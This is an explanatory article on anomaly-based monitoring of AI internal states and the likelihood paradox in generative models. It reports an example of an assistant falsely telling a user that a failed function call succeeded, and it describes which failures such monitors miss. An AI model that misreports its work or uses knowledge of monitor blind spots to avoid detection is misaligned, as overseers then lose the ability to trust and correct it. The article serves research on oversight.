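# Abnormal internal states that look typical, and the limits of anomaly-based oversight

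## What is anomaly-based oversight, and what must be true for it to work?

In anomaly-based oversight, an overseer collects examples of an AI system working properly, describes them statistically, and treats a large departure from that description as a reason to block a reply or call in a person. The examples are usually records of internal states, the vectors of numbers that a neural network computes between its input and its output. The overseer does not have to list the ways the system might fail.

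The most common distance measure in this field dates from 1936. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) applied it to the internal states of image classifiers. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), a research agenda, described anomaly detectors as crucial tools for warning human operators of hazards and detecting new kinds of misuse. More recently, *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested these methods on language models, using seven kinds of misbehavior excluded from the monitors' training data, including jailbreaks, deception and scheming.

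### From an input to an alarm

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. Each layer of the model then revises these vectors in turn. Meta's Llama-3-8B has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each vector, so every token produces a sequence of internal states, each a point in a 4,096-dimensional representation space. The model predicts the next token from the final state in that sequence.

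To build a monitor, the overseer chooses a layer and a token position, runs the model on a reference set of cases known to be fine, and saves the internal states there. A statistical summary of those states defines normal. The monitor gives each new state an anomaly score, which measures how far the state is from that summary, and flags it if the score is above a threshold. The overseer can set the threshold using only normal cases, for instance at the value that 99% of their scores stay below.

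*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) describes an anomaly-based monitor that reads the model's states at the last token of the prompt, before the model replies. It subtracts each layer's state from the next layer's, and the mean and standard deviation of every coordinate of these differences are estimated from 200 clean examples. The monitor uses these estimates to give a new prompt one score per layer, then combines the scores into a single number. If that number exceeds the 90th percentile of the clean examples, the user gets a stock fallback message instead of an answer. About 10% of clean prompts should therefore set off the alarm. In tests on models with planted backdoors (hidden behaviors that a trigger in the prompt sets off), the average false-alarm rate ranged from 12.5% to 15.7%, depending on the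 model.

Other designs differ mostly in which activations they read and how many safe examples they collect. Feng and colleagues use the final hidden layer and accept false alarms on 1% of ordinary safe conversations. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) reads one layer in the middle or later part of the network, at the last token of the model's response, and uses about 206,000 safe examples.

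### Two distance scores

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a state $h$ lies from the mean $\mu$ of the reference set, in units that depend on direction:

$$D(h)=\sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h-\mu)}$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. Its inverse gives more weight to deviations in directions where normal states vary less. For a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, the log density at $h$ equals a constant minus $D(h)^2/2$, so density falls as distance grows. For image classifiers, Lee and colleagues compute one mean per category and use the distance to the nearest mean. In their tests, this separated unfamiliar pictures from familiar ones better than straight-line distance did.

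Real internal states may not be Gaussian. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ran a statistical test on a classifier's states, and the states failed it. They therefore keep the whole reference set and use the distance to the $k$-th closest member,

$$r_k(h)=\lVert h-h_{(k)}\rVert,$$

after rescaling every vector to length one. On a standard collection of 50,000 training photographs they set $k$ to 50.

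A two-dimensional toy example shows how the scores differ. Suppose the reference set holds four states, at (10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, 1) and (−10, −1). Their mean is (0, 0), their variance is 100 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second, and the covariance is zero. The Mahalanobis distance is then $\sqrt{x^2/100+y^2}$, which is 1.41 for each reference state. For three new states, with $k=1$ and no rescaling, the scores are as follows.

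| New state | Straight-line distance from the mean | Mahalanobis distance | Distance to nearest neighbor |
|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 0) | 8.0 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| (0, 4) | 4.0 | 4.0 | 10.4 |
| (0, 0) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |

The state at (0, 4) is half as far from the mean as the one at (8, 0), but its Mahalanobis distance is five times as large because normal states vary little along the second axis. The state at (0, 0) is normal by Mahalanobis distance but very abnormal by nearest-neighbor distance, because it lies in the empty space between two clusters of normal states. So whether a state counts as an outlier depends on how we describe normal states as well as on the state itself.

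### How researchers grade a detector

The usual grade is the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, writes it as a probability:

$$\text{AUROC}=\Pr(S^+>S^-)+\tfrac12\Pr(S^+=S^-),$$

where $S^+$ is the score of a random anomaly and $S^-$ that of a random normal case. If three normal cases score 1, 2 and 3 and two anomalies score 2.5 and 4, the anomaly has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, and the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. A value below 0.5 means that the detector tends to rank anomalies as more normal than the normal cases.

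FPR@95 is the share of out-of-distribution (OOD) cases that a monitor accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of normal cases. OOD cases come from a different distribution than the reference data. The name confuses newcomers because a "false positive" here is an anomaly that the monitor misses. The threshold fixes the rate of false alarms, meaning normal cases that the monitor flags, at 5% of normal cases.

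A monitor with a good AUROC can still be unusable as an alarm. Gao examined a monitor meant to predict whether an AI agent would carry out malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. It had an AUROC of 0.922, but at a threshold meant to hold false alarms to 5%, it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt, a sample two short of the minimum Gao had set for a firm conclusion. That monitor learned from labeled examples, but the same problem can arise with any score, because the AUROC averages over all thresholds and an overseer must choose one. Repeated checks also produce more false alarms. If each check has a 5% false-alarm rate, a harmless task that passes through ten independent checks sets off at least one alarm with probability $1-0.95^{10}$, or 40.1%.

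### Why overseers want it

Overseers lack labeled examples of the failures they most need to catch. Chen and colleagues note that new attacks and new categories of harm keep arising, and a classifier trained on the old ones may not work on them. Feng and colleagues give the example of function calls, the requests a model sends to outside software. In their training data, every call succeeds and every such conversation is labeled safe, so a guard model (a classifier that marks conversations as safe or unsafe) learns to treat function calls as safe in general. Later a call fails, but the assistant tells the user it worked, and the guard model marks the conversation as safe. An anomaly detector could still flag the conversation simply because the reference data contains no failed calls.

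Anomaly-based oversight is appealing because it is general. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) stresses that the method needs no assumption about what triggers the abnormal behavior. It still requires an assumption about where that behavior shows up.

### What can be unusual

Four things are easy to confuse in anomaly-based oversight. An input is unusual if it comes from a different distribution than the training or reference data. An internal state is unusual if it lies far from the reference set at the monitored layer. An internal process is unusual if the model reaches its output by a different mechanism than in normal operation, even when the output looks fine. Researchers call the search for such cases mechanistic anomaly detection. Finally, an output can be wrong or harmful even if the input, internal state and process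 were all ordinary.

Any of these can occur without the others. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier that has learned only to tell cats from dogs. It may confidently mislabel an airplane whose features match those that separate the two animals, because its training gave it no reason to represent what sets airplanes apart. The airplane is an unusual input, but the internal state it produces need not be unusual. Two different processes can also, in principle, produce the same final state, and a monitor that reads only the last layer can't distinguish them. The layer-to-layer differences that Min and colleagues use contain some information about the process.

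Higher accuracy on familiar inputs also does not always come with better detection of unfamiliar ones, although researchers had commonly assumed it did. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, ran 21 detectors on 56 image classifiers that shared one architecture but were trained differently. On average across the detectors, detection improved with accuracy only up to about 76%, the accuracy of the standard version. Above that, detection got slightly worse as accuracy rose.

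### The premise and its two claims

Johnston and colleagues hypothesize that anomalous cases produce network behavior that is a statistical outlier relative to normal behavior, and the method rests on this premise. An overseer who uses a monitor with score $s$ and threshold $\tau$ relies on two separate claims.

- **Failures are outliers.** When the system fails, its internal state scores above the threshold: $\Pr(s(h)>\tau\mid\text{failure})$ is close to 1.
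- **Outliers are failures.** When a state scores above the threshold, something has gone wrong often enough to justify the response: $\Pr(\text{failure}\mid s(h)>\tau)$ is not too small.

Feng and colleagues added a Mahalanobis score to a guard model built on Google's Gemma 2 9B language model, and their results include an example of each combination.

| | State scores as an outlier | State scores as typical |
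|---|---|---|
| **The system fails** | Correct alarm: many jailbreaks (the share caught rose from 46.3% to 64.7%) | Missed failure: nearly all false reports about function calls (2.7% caught) |
| **The system works** | False alarm: harmless conversations in Swahili (98.4% flagged) | Correctly left alone: 99% of ordinary safe conversations |

Feng and colleagues use false reports about function calls to explain why one would want an anomaly detector. A person reading the conversation would see that the input is new, but the combined score rarely crosses the threshold. Detection was no better for insecure computer code, at 1.8%.

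Either claim can hold while the other fails. If all failures and all Swahili conversations were outliers, the monitor would catch every failure but also raise many false alarms. If only failures were outliers, but most failures looked typical, the monitor would raise no false alarms but miss most failures. The two problems also need different remedies. When Feng and colleagues added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the reference set, false alarms on Swahili fell from 98.4% to 7.6%, and the average share of misbehavior caught did not fall. Adding normal data cannot similarly reduce missed failures if the failing states lie where normal states lie.

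The problem is not limited to Swahili. Chen and colleagues added two kinds of harmless but unfamiliar text to the normal test cases for one of their own detectors. Its AUROC then ranged from 0.265 to 0.750 across six models. On three of them it fell below 0.5, which means the detector tended to rank the harmless unfamiliar text as more anomalous than the harmful cases.

The same split appears in older work on image classifiers. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs by telling it which pictures were unfamiliar, and counted how many of the classifier's errors it would stop. With pictures of new kinds of object, it let more than 7% of errors through in most experiments, because the classifier also made mistakes on familiar pictures. With altered pictures it missed more. It also rejected correct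 answers. For example, it rejected photographs brightened by a factor of two, although one classifier was still right on 80% of them. These figures concern unusual inputs, not unusual internal states, but better detection of unfamiliarity could not change them because the simulated detector was already perfect. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, a study of software that finds the runway during landing, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) accordingly treat unfamiliar inputs and model errors as separate targets for separate monitors.

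### Anomaly detectors and probes

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on labeled internal states to recognize one property, such as whether a response is harmful. It may use the same layer as an anomaly detector and output a similar-looking score, but it is trained on both normal and failing cases, while the detector is trained only on normal ones. For a probe to work, failures must therefore differ from normal cases in some consistent way, but they don't have to be far from them.

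In the toy example above, suppose every failure produces the state (11, 0). Its Mahalanobis distance is 1.1, below the 1.41 of every reference state. Its nearest neighbor is 1.4 away, while the reference states are at least 2 from each other. By both scores, the failures look more typical than the reference states. Yet a probe with a threshold of 10.5 on the first coordinate separates the failures from the reference states perfectly.

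Chen and colleagues measured the gap on real states. On Mistral's Ministral 8B model, the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.892, and a linear probe had one of 0.993. At a 5% false alarm rate, the detector caught 45.8% of unsafe cases and the probe caught 96.4%. The comparison favors the probe because it learned from unsafe examples. Feng and colleagues' guard model, which also learns from labels, caught 90.8% of unsafe conversations of the kind it was trained on, but an average of 38.8% across seven kinds it wasn't trained on.

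So a probe's success is no evidence that failures are outliers, and a detector can fail even when the internal states contain the relevant information. To check whether they do, Li and colleagues train a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on both normal and OOD examples. They use its score to estimate the best that any method could achieve on the same states. When the oracle does well and the distance score does badly, the states do contain the difference, and the overseer lacks only the knowledge of which direction separates the two groups.

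## Why do generative models rate unfamiliar data as more likely than familiar data?

Anomaly detection with the Mahalanobis distance fits a Gaussian to normal data and flags inputs with low density. The same idea works with any model that computes a density. In *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994), Christopher Bishop proposed fitting a density model to a neural network's training inputs and rejecting new inputs with low density, since the network had probably learned from few examples like them.

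For a long time, nobody had a good density model for data as complicated as photographs. Deep generative models, which are neural networks trained to assign high density to their training examples, seemed to fill that gap. Total probability always equals one, so raising the density of familiar images must lower it elsewhere, and unfamiliar images should end up with low density.

### House numbers and photographs

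Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found the opposite. They trained a generative model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs of dogs, trucks, horses and other common objects. They then computed the likelihood of new CIFAR-10 photographs and of SVHN, a collection of house numbers from Google Street View. They report likelihood in bits per dimension,

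$$\text{BPD}(x)=-\frac{\log_2 p(x)}{D},$$

where $D$ is the number of values in the image. Lower means more likely. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels and three color values per pixel, so $D$ is 3,072. Multiplying by $D$ gives a total with a practical meaning: a compression program built on the model would need about that many bits to store the image.

| Glow trained on | Test images | Bits per dimension | Bits per image |
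|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | New CIFAR-10 photographs | 3.464 | 10,641 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN house numbers | 2.389 | 7,339 |
| CIFAR-10 | A uniform gray square | 0.589 | 1,809 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random pixels | 15.773 | 48,455 |
| FashionMNIST | New FashionMNIST clothing | 2.958 | 2,319 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST handwritten digits | 1.833 | 1,437 |

On average, an image of house numbers (SVHN) needs 3,302 fewer bits than a new photograph from the collection that the model was trained on. Averaged on the log scale, the density of the house numbers is about $10^{994}$ times as high. Overfitting cannot explain this, because the training photographs also needed more bits than the house numbers, at 3.386 per dimension. A few odd images don't explain it either, since the whole distribution of SVHN scores is shifted toward higher likelihood. The model assigns extremely low likelihood to some strange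 inputs, such as random pixels, but it assigns the highest likelihood in the table to a blank image.

The effect occurs in only one direction. A Glow model trained on SVHN gives CIFAR-10 photographs a lower likelihood than house numbers. It encodes new house numbers at 2.057 bits per dimension, only 0.33 fewer than the model trained on photographs, so both models need few bits for them.

Nalisnick and colleagues saw the same pattern with other data. A model trained on celebrity faces rated house numbers as more likely than faces, and one trained on ImageNet, a large and varied photograph collection, rated them as more likely than ImageNet photographs. The pattern also appeared in PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from earlier ones, and in the variational autoencoder, which compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs it. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow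 models left the gap almost unchanged. Stopping the training early would not have helped either, because house numbers had higher likelihoods throughout training.

### Taking the likelihood apart

Glow is a normalizing flow. It uses an invertible function $f$ to turn an image $x$ into a latent vector $z$ of the same size, and training pushes the latent vectors of familiar images toward a standard Gaussian distribution. The log-likelihood is then the sum of two terms:

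$$\log p(x)=\log p_z(f(x))+\log\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|.$$

The first term is the log density of the latent vector. The second, the volume term, measures how much $f$ stretches space around the image. In one dimension, if $f$ doubles lengths near a point, the probability in a short interval there spreads over an interval twice as long in latent space, so the density at the original point is twice the latent density.

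Nalisnick and colleagues plotted the two terms separately. The latent density was slightly lower for house numbers than for photographs, as it should be for unfamiliar data, but the volume term was much higher for house numbers and outweighed this difference. To test whether the volume term was the cause, they built a version of Glow in which that term is the same for every image. House numbers still came out more likely, so the effect does not require variation in the volume term, even though that variation produces it in ordinary Glow.

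### The variance account

The constant-volume model is simple enough to analyze. Let $p^*$ be the distribution of the training images and $q$ that of the unfamiliar ones. Nalisnick and colleagues approximate the model's log density around a point $x_0$ by its value there, its slope and its curvature:

$$\log p(x)\approx\log p(x_0)+g^\top(x-x_0)+\tfrac12(x-x_0)^\top H(x-x_0).$$

Here $g$ is the gradient and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives. They average this over each distribution and subtract. The constant cancels. If both distributions have mean $x_0$, the slope term vanishes too, which leaves

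$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p(x)]\approx\tfrac12\,\text{Tr}\{H(\Sigma_q-\Sigma_{p^*})\},$$

where the two $\Sigma$ are covariance matrices. Around a peak the density curves downward and $H$ is negative, so data that vary less than the training data get a higher average likelihood.

For the constant-volume model with a Gaussian latent distribution of variance $\sigma^2$, and ignoring correlations between pixels, the difference between SVHN and CIFAR-10 becomes

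$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\left[12.3\,\alpha_1^2+6.5\,\alpha_2^2+14.5\,\alpha_3^2\right]\ge 0.$$

The three numbers are how much CIFAR-10's pixel variance, summed over the image, exceeds SVHN's in each color channel. The $\alpha$ values depend on the model's weights, but their squares can't be negative, so the formula predicts that the model will rate SVHN as more likely whatever its weights are. This fits the failure of both averaging and early stopping. Nalisnick and colleagues write that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, meaning that it has about the same mean and a smaller spread.

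Small differences in each coordinate can add up to a large difference in log density. Suppose the model is a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, and the unfamiliar data have the same mean but half the standard deviation. Each coordinate lowers the average log density by half its variance, or by 0.5 for familiar data and 0.125 for unfamiliar data. The average log density of the unfamiliar data is therefore higher by 0.375 per coordinate, or 1,152 over the whole vector.

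Nalisnick and colleagues also tested a prediction of this account. Moving every pixel toward middle gray should raise an image's likelihood because it reduces the image's variance. The likelihood rose for both CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

This explanation is weak because it ignores correlations. In *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!*, Just and Ghosal (2019) point out that a ball in the hole of a ring can have the same mean as the ring and less variance along every axis, yet the two don't overlap. They fitted a single Gaussian with a full covariance matrix to CIFAR-10. Its average log density was about 5,060 for new photographs and about −199,300 for images of house numbers, and it separated the two sets with an AUROC of 1.0.

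The curvature approximation is exact for a Gaussian, with $H=-\Sigma_{p^*}^{-1}$. House numbers vary less than photographs in each pixel, so such a heavy penalty must come from combinations of pixels along which photographs hardly vary. The state at (0, 4) in the earlier toy example had a large Mahalanobis distance for the same reason. Low variance in each pixel therefore does not make unfamiliar images likely under every model.

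### Simple images and entropy

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, offer a more general explanation. For any data distribution $Q$ and model $P_\theta$,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\log p_\theta(x)]=-D_{\text{KL}}(Q\,\Vert\,P_\theta)-\mathbb{H}[Q].$$

The KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how badly the model fits $Q$. The entropy $\mathbb{H}[Q]$ measures how varied the data are, regardless of the model. Unfamiliar data fit the model worse, which lowers their likelihood, but if they are also much less varied, their lower entropy can raise it by more than the poor fit lowers it.

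For example, a working camera might output an identical black frame half the time and otherwise one of 50 different scenes, each with an overall probability of 1%. A perfect model of this camera gives normal output an average log probability of −3.8 bits. If the camera breaks and sends only black frames, the average rises to −1 bit, so the model rates the broken camera's output as more likely than normal output even though the model contains no error. In the formula, the broken camera has a divergence of 1 bit and no entropy, while the working camera has no divergence and 3.8 bits of entropy.

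Individual scores could overlap a lot even if unfamiliar data has a higher average, so Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem compare a random unfamiliar input with a random familiar one. If the unfamiliar input's log-likelihood minus the familiar input's has a positive mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the unfamiliar input scores higher with probability at least $1-\sigma^2/\mu^2$. That bound is 96% when $\mu$ is five times $\sigma$.

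Two experiments from 2026 support the entropy account. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, trained a newer kind of flow on CIFAR-10 and tested it on damaged copies of CIFAR-10 photographs. Likelihood had an AUROC of 1.00 for detecting added Gaussian noise, which makes images less predictable, but only 0.20 for Gaussian blur and 0.19 for altered contrast. The model usually assigned blurred pictures a higher likelihood than intact ones.

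Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, added faint random noise to house numbers, which raises their pixel variance. Once the noise's standard deviation passed about 0.01, Glow separated the house numbers from the photographs almost perfectly. If Kim and Yoon scaled pixel values from 0 to 1, as Nalisnick and colleagues did, noise at that level adds only 0.0001 to the variance of each pixel value. The house numbers' variance is on average about 0.011 lower than the photographs', a gap about a hundred times as large, so pixel variance alone can't explain the reversal.

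The entropy account explains why house numbers get higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 images once a model has put substantial density on them, but not why the model puts it there. If house numbers could never occur in the distribution behind CIFAR-10, a perfect model would give them zero density, and the divergence would be infinite however low their entropy. Lily Zhang, Mark Goldstein and Rajesh Ranganath argued in 2021 that errors in the fitted model are the more likely cause, and Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem concede that fit may be part of the problem.

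### Why density ends up on unfamiliar images

One answer is that the architecture of many image models leads them to learn mostly how neighboring pixels relate, and these relations are similar in all sorts of pictures. Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh (2021) tested this in *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling*, using a PixelCNN that predicted each pixel only from pixels at most three away. The images it generates are locally smooth but show nothing recognizable. After training on CIFAR-10, it needed 3.25 bits per dimension to encode new photographs, compared with 3.12 for an ordinary PixelCNN, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. Both models needed only 2.13 for images of house numbers.

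Learning about larger shapes therefore improved the ordinary model's score by 0.13 bits per dimension on photographs and not at all on house numbers. The scores for the two collections differed by about 1 bit per dimension, nearly eight times as much. A score like this mostly measures texture, so it unsurprisingly fails to detect a change of subject.

Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019), in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, examine the prior instead, which is the distribution that latent vectors are assumed to follow. The prior usually has a single peak, while real data often fall into clusters. A smooth invertible function can't split one peak into two fully separate clusters, so some density remains between them. In a two-dimensional test, a flow with a single-peaked prior gave points between two clusters an average log-likelihood of −4.87, not far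 below the −3.25 of familiar points. With a two-peaked prior, the average for the points in between fell to −40.11.

A two-peaked prior also made handwritten digits much less likely under models trained on pictures of trousers and sneakers. But when Kamoi and Kobayashi trained single-peaked models on sneakers alone, so that the data had only one cluster, digits still received high likelihoods. They also used small subsets of the data, because the full collections would have needed many clusters. The prior matters, but it is probably not the main cause of the high likelihoods.

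Just and Ghosal attribute the problem to optimization. House numbers (SVHN) and photographs (CIFAR-10) are easy to tell apart. A network with three hidden units, given only 30 summary values per image, correctly classified 99.1% of the house numbers and 95.6% of the photographs. They conclude that a sufficiently flexible model should also be able to separate the two datasets if training goes well. Some of their flow models, built without the convolutional layers common in image models, separated them perfectly.

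The results on clothing and digits, however, suggest that poor fitting is not the whole problem. Across three flows, the average log-likelihood of new clothing pictures rose from 613 to 1,749 and then 1,906. Better fitting should have improved the detection of digits, but the AUROC fell from 0.918 to 0.735 and then 0.5. The evidence favors architecture over optimization as the cause, and which unfamiliar images receive higher likelihoods depends on their entropy.

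### How well the repairs held up

The entropy formula suggests a remedy. Train a second, more general reference model $R_\phi$ and score each input by the ratio of the two likelihoods. On average,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(x)}{r_\phi(x)}\right]=D_{\text{KL}}(Q\,\Vert\,R_\phi)-D_{\text{KL}}(Q\,\Vert\,P_\theta),$$

and the entropy has canceled. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem trace the idea of a ratio back to Bishop's 1994 paper, the same one that proposed a density threshold.

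Researchers have tried several reference models. Jie Ren and colleagues trained one on randomly altered copies of the training data so it would capture only background statistics. Robin Schirrmeister and colleagues used a model of a large general image collection. Joan Serrà and colleagues used the image's compressed PNG file size, which corrects directly for complexity. Zhang and colleagues divided the likelihood under their full model by the likelihood under their short-sighted one, which leaves the contribution of larger shapes. On their test pairs, most familiar images then scored higher than the unfamiliar ones. But each ratio requires a choice of which image features to discount, and a density model of normal data alone doesn't determine that choice.

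Bomatter and colleagues retested the PNG correction and a repair that trains five models and penalizes images on which the models' likelihoods disagree. They also proposed a new test, whose results are in the last column. The entries are AUROCs.

| Training data | Unfamiliar data | Raw likelihood | PNG correction | Five-model penalty | Latent-vector test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.782 | 0.332 | 0.946 |
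| CIFAR-10 | Celebrity faces | 0.496 | 0.615 | 0.450 | 0.671 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.729 | 0.745 | 0.986 |
| Celebrity faces | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.224 | 0.609 | 0.910 |
| Celebrity faces | SVHN | 0.179 | 0.077 | 0.449 | 0.986 |

The PNG correction helps a great deal on the pair of datasets that made the problem famous, but with models trained on faces it is worse than no correction. The five-model penalty assumes that models disagree more about unfamiliar images, and here they didn't. The next section covers another family of corrections, which accept only likelihoods close to the average for normal data.

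The latent-vector test ignores the likelihood. If an image is familiar, the 3,072 numbers in its latent vector should look like independent draws from a bell curve, so Bomatter and colleagues check whether the values have that distribution and whether they form regular patterns. Images of house numbers often produce a checkerboard pattern in the latent vector, so an image with a very high density can still be clearly abnormal by this measure. However, the test separates faces from CIFAR-10 photographs only moderately well, and it flags some ordinary photographs because they have large plain backgrounds.

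Kim and Yoon's fix adds noise to every input before computing its likelihood, and adds more to inputs that a separate, pretrained network rates as less similar to the training images. This restored the expected ranking on ten pairs of datasets. The method worked about as well when they gave the flow only the noise, without the image. The pretrained network was supplying the information about the image's content, and the likelihood only reflected the amount of noise.

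Montazeran and Köthe (2025), in *OOD Detection with Immature Models*, score an image by how strongly a training step on it would change the model's parameters. With this score, Glow models stopped early in training mostly matched or beat fully trained ones. In August 2026, *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* still treated the failure of likelihood as an open problem, and criticized the usual fixes for reducing all the evidence to one or a few numbers.

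### Better models, worse detectors

Li and colleagues argue that stronger generative models need not solve this problem, because describing normal data well and detecting anomalies well are different goals. Suppose normal data follow a bell curve with mean 0, anomalies follow one with mean 2, and both have standard deviation 1. A model with mean 0 describes the normal data perfectly, and its density detects the anomalies with an AUROC of about 0.86. A model with its mean far to the left describes the normal data badly, but its AUROC is about 0.92, because its density falls steadily from left to right across the data, which is the best possible ranking here. Choosing such a model requires knowing that the anomalies lie on the right.

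Li and colleagues found the same conflict in three experiments on real data. In the first, they fitted a mixture of Gaussians, one per category, to the internal features of ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. The best-fitting version is equivalent to the Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues. They then replaced the mixture's covariance matrix step by step with the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike. The fit to normal data got worse at every step, while detection of photographs from unfamiliar categories got better. Lee and colleagues had found that Mahalanobis distance worked better than straight-line distance, so which distance works better evidently depends on the kind of anomaly.

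The second experiment used RealNVP flows of different sizes, trained on celebrity faces, to detect CIFAR-10 photographs. The flows with the worst fit detected poorly. As fit improved, detection improved at first, then leveled off and eventually declined.

The third experiment used a Diffusion Transformer, an image generator that learns to remove noise from pictures. Its error at this task gives an approximate bound on the likelihood, so unfamiliar pictures should produce larger errors. The error worked reasonably well for detecting photographs of plants and animals from a collection called iNaturalist, but it failed badly on close-ups of textures. The model had never trained on the texture collection, yet it often reconstructed those pictures accurately from noisy versions. That ability is useful for generating images, but it kept the error too low to flag the textures as unfamiliar.

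### From pixels to internal states

This evidence shows that low density is not a reliable sign of unfamiliarity in general. But almost all of it comes from image models, and the causes identified above, such as local texture and plain backgrounds, are properties of pictures. Showing that a language model's failures have high density among its internal states would require separate evidence.

Some evidence suggests that the reversal is rare outside images. In *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) applied a simple flow to 47 tabular data sets. Its AUROC fell below 0.5 on only one, and its average of 0.858 was the best of 14 methods. They also tested ten sets of embeddings, which are vectors that a pretrained network computes from images or text and are therefore similar to internal states. None showed a clear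 reversal, but detection was uneven, with an AUROC of 0.95 on embeddings of CIFAR-10 images, 0.58 on those of house numbers and 0.50 on those of film reviews. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) similarly reports that densities from latent diffusion models matched other detectors on CIFAR-10 but clearly did worse on a set of 200 ImageNet categories.

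Kim and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the number of dimensions and how strongly the features are correlated. When the entropy difference favors the anomalies, its effect can grow in proportion to the number of dimensions. They tested the effect of dimensionality by compressing images before fitting a flow. The AUROC for telling photographs in CIFAR-100 (a relative of CIFAR-10 with 100 categories) from house numbers rose from 0.084 with 1,024 components per image to 0.349 with 30. The image embeddings whose dimensions they examined had 512 numbers each, while an internal state of Llama-3-8B has 4,096, so the reassuring result for embeddings may not hold for language models either.

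## What is the typical set, and does testing for typicality repair the failure?

A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 gives images of house numbers a higher density than CIFAR-10 images, yet the images it generates never look like house numbers. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) suggests that this happens because a model's samples come from the regions that hold most of its probability, which in high dimensions need not be the regions of highest density. The paper therefore proposes checking whether an input is typical, meaning that its density is close to the usual density of normal data, neither much lower nor much higher.

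### Likely outcomes and typical outcomes

The idea of a typical set goes back to Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of communication. Suppose a coin lands heads 75% of the time and is flipped 100 times. The most likely single sequence is 100 heads, which is about 850 billion times as likely as any particular sequence of 75 heads and 25 tails. But there are about $2.4\times10^{23}$ sequences with 75 heads and only one with 100, so in practice all heads never comes up. Sequences with 65 to 85 heads make up about 0.2% of all possible sequences, but one of them comes up about 98% of the time.

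The formal definition uses the information content of an outcome, $-\log p(x)$, which is larger for rarer outcomes. Its average is the entropy $\mathbb{H}$. A sequence of $N$ independent draws belongs to the typical set if its average information content is within a small tolerance $\epsilon$ of the entropy:

$$\left|-\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p(x_n)-\mathbb{H}\right|\le\epsilon.$$

The coin has an entropy of 0.81 bits per flip. A sequence with 75 heads averages exactly that, while one with 100 heads averages only 0.42 bits, so the all-heads sequence is not typical when the tolerance is small.

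This average converges to the entropy as $N$ grows. This result, called the asymptotic equipartition property, is the law of large numbers applied to information content. For long enough sequences, the typical set therefore holds more than $1-\epsilon$ of the probability, even though it usually contains only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences and often excludes the most likely one.

### A Gaussian in 768 dimensions

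Now take a standard Gaussian in 768 dimensions, the size of an internal state in the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 language model. For a single point, the definition reduces to

$$\tfrac12\left|\,768-\lVert x\rVert^2\right|\le\epsilon,$$

so a point is typical when its distance from the center is near $\sqrt{768}$, or 27.7. Nearly all samples lie in a thin shell at that radius, with about 99% between 25.9 and 29.5.

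The density is highest at the center, where the log density is 768/2, or 384 nats (units of natural logarithm), higher than on the shell. This makes the center about $10^{167}$ times as dense. Samples still don't fall near the center, because the region around it has so little volume. Moving from the shell to half its radius raises the density by a factor of $e^{288}$, but the volume of a thin shell shrinks by a factor of about $e^{532}$. The chance that a sample lands within that half radius is below $10^{-106}$.

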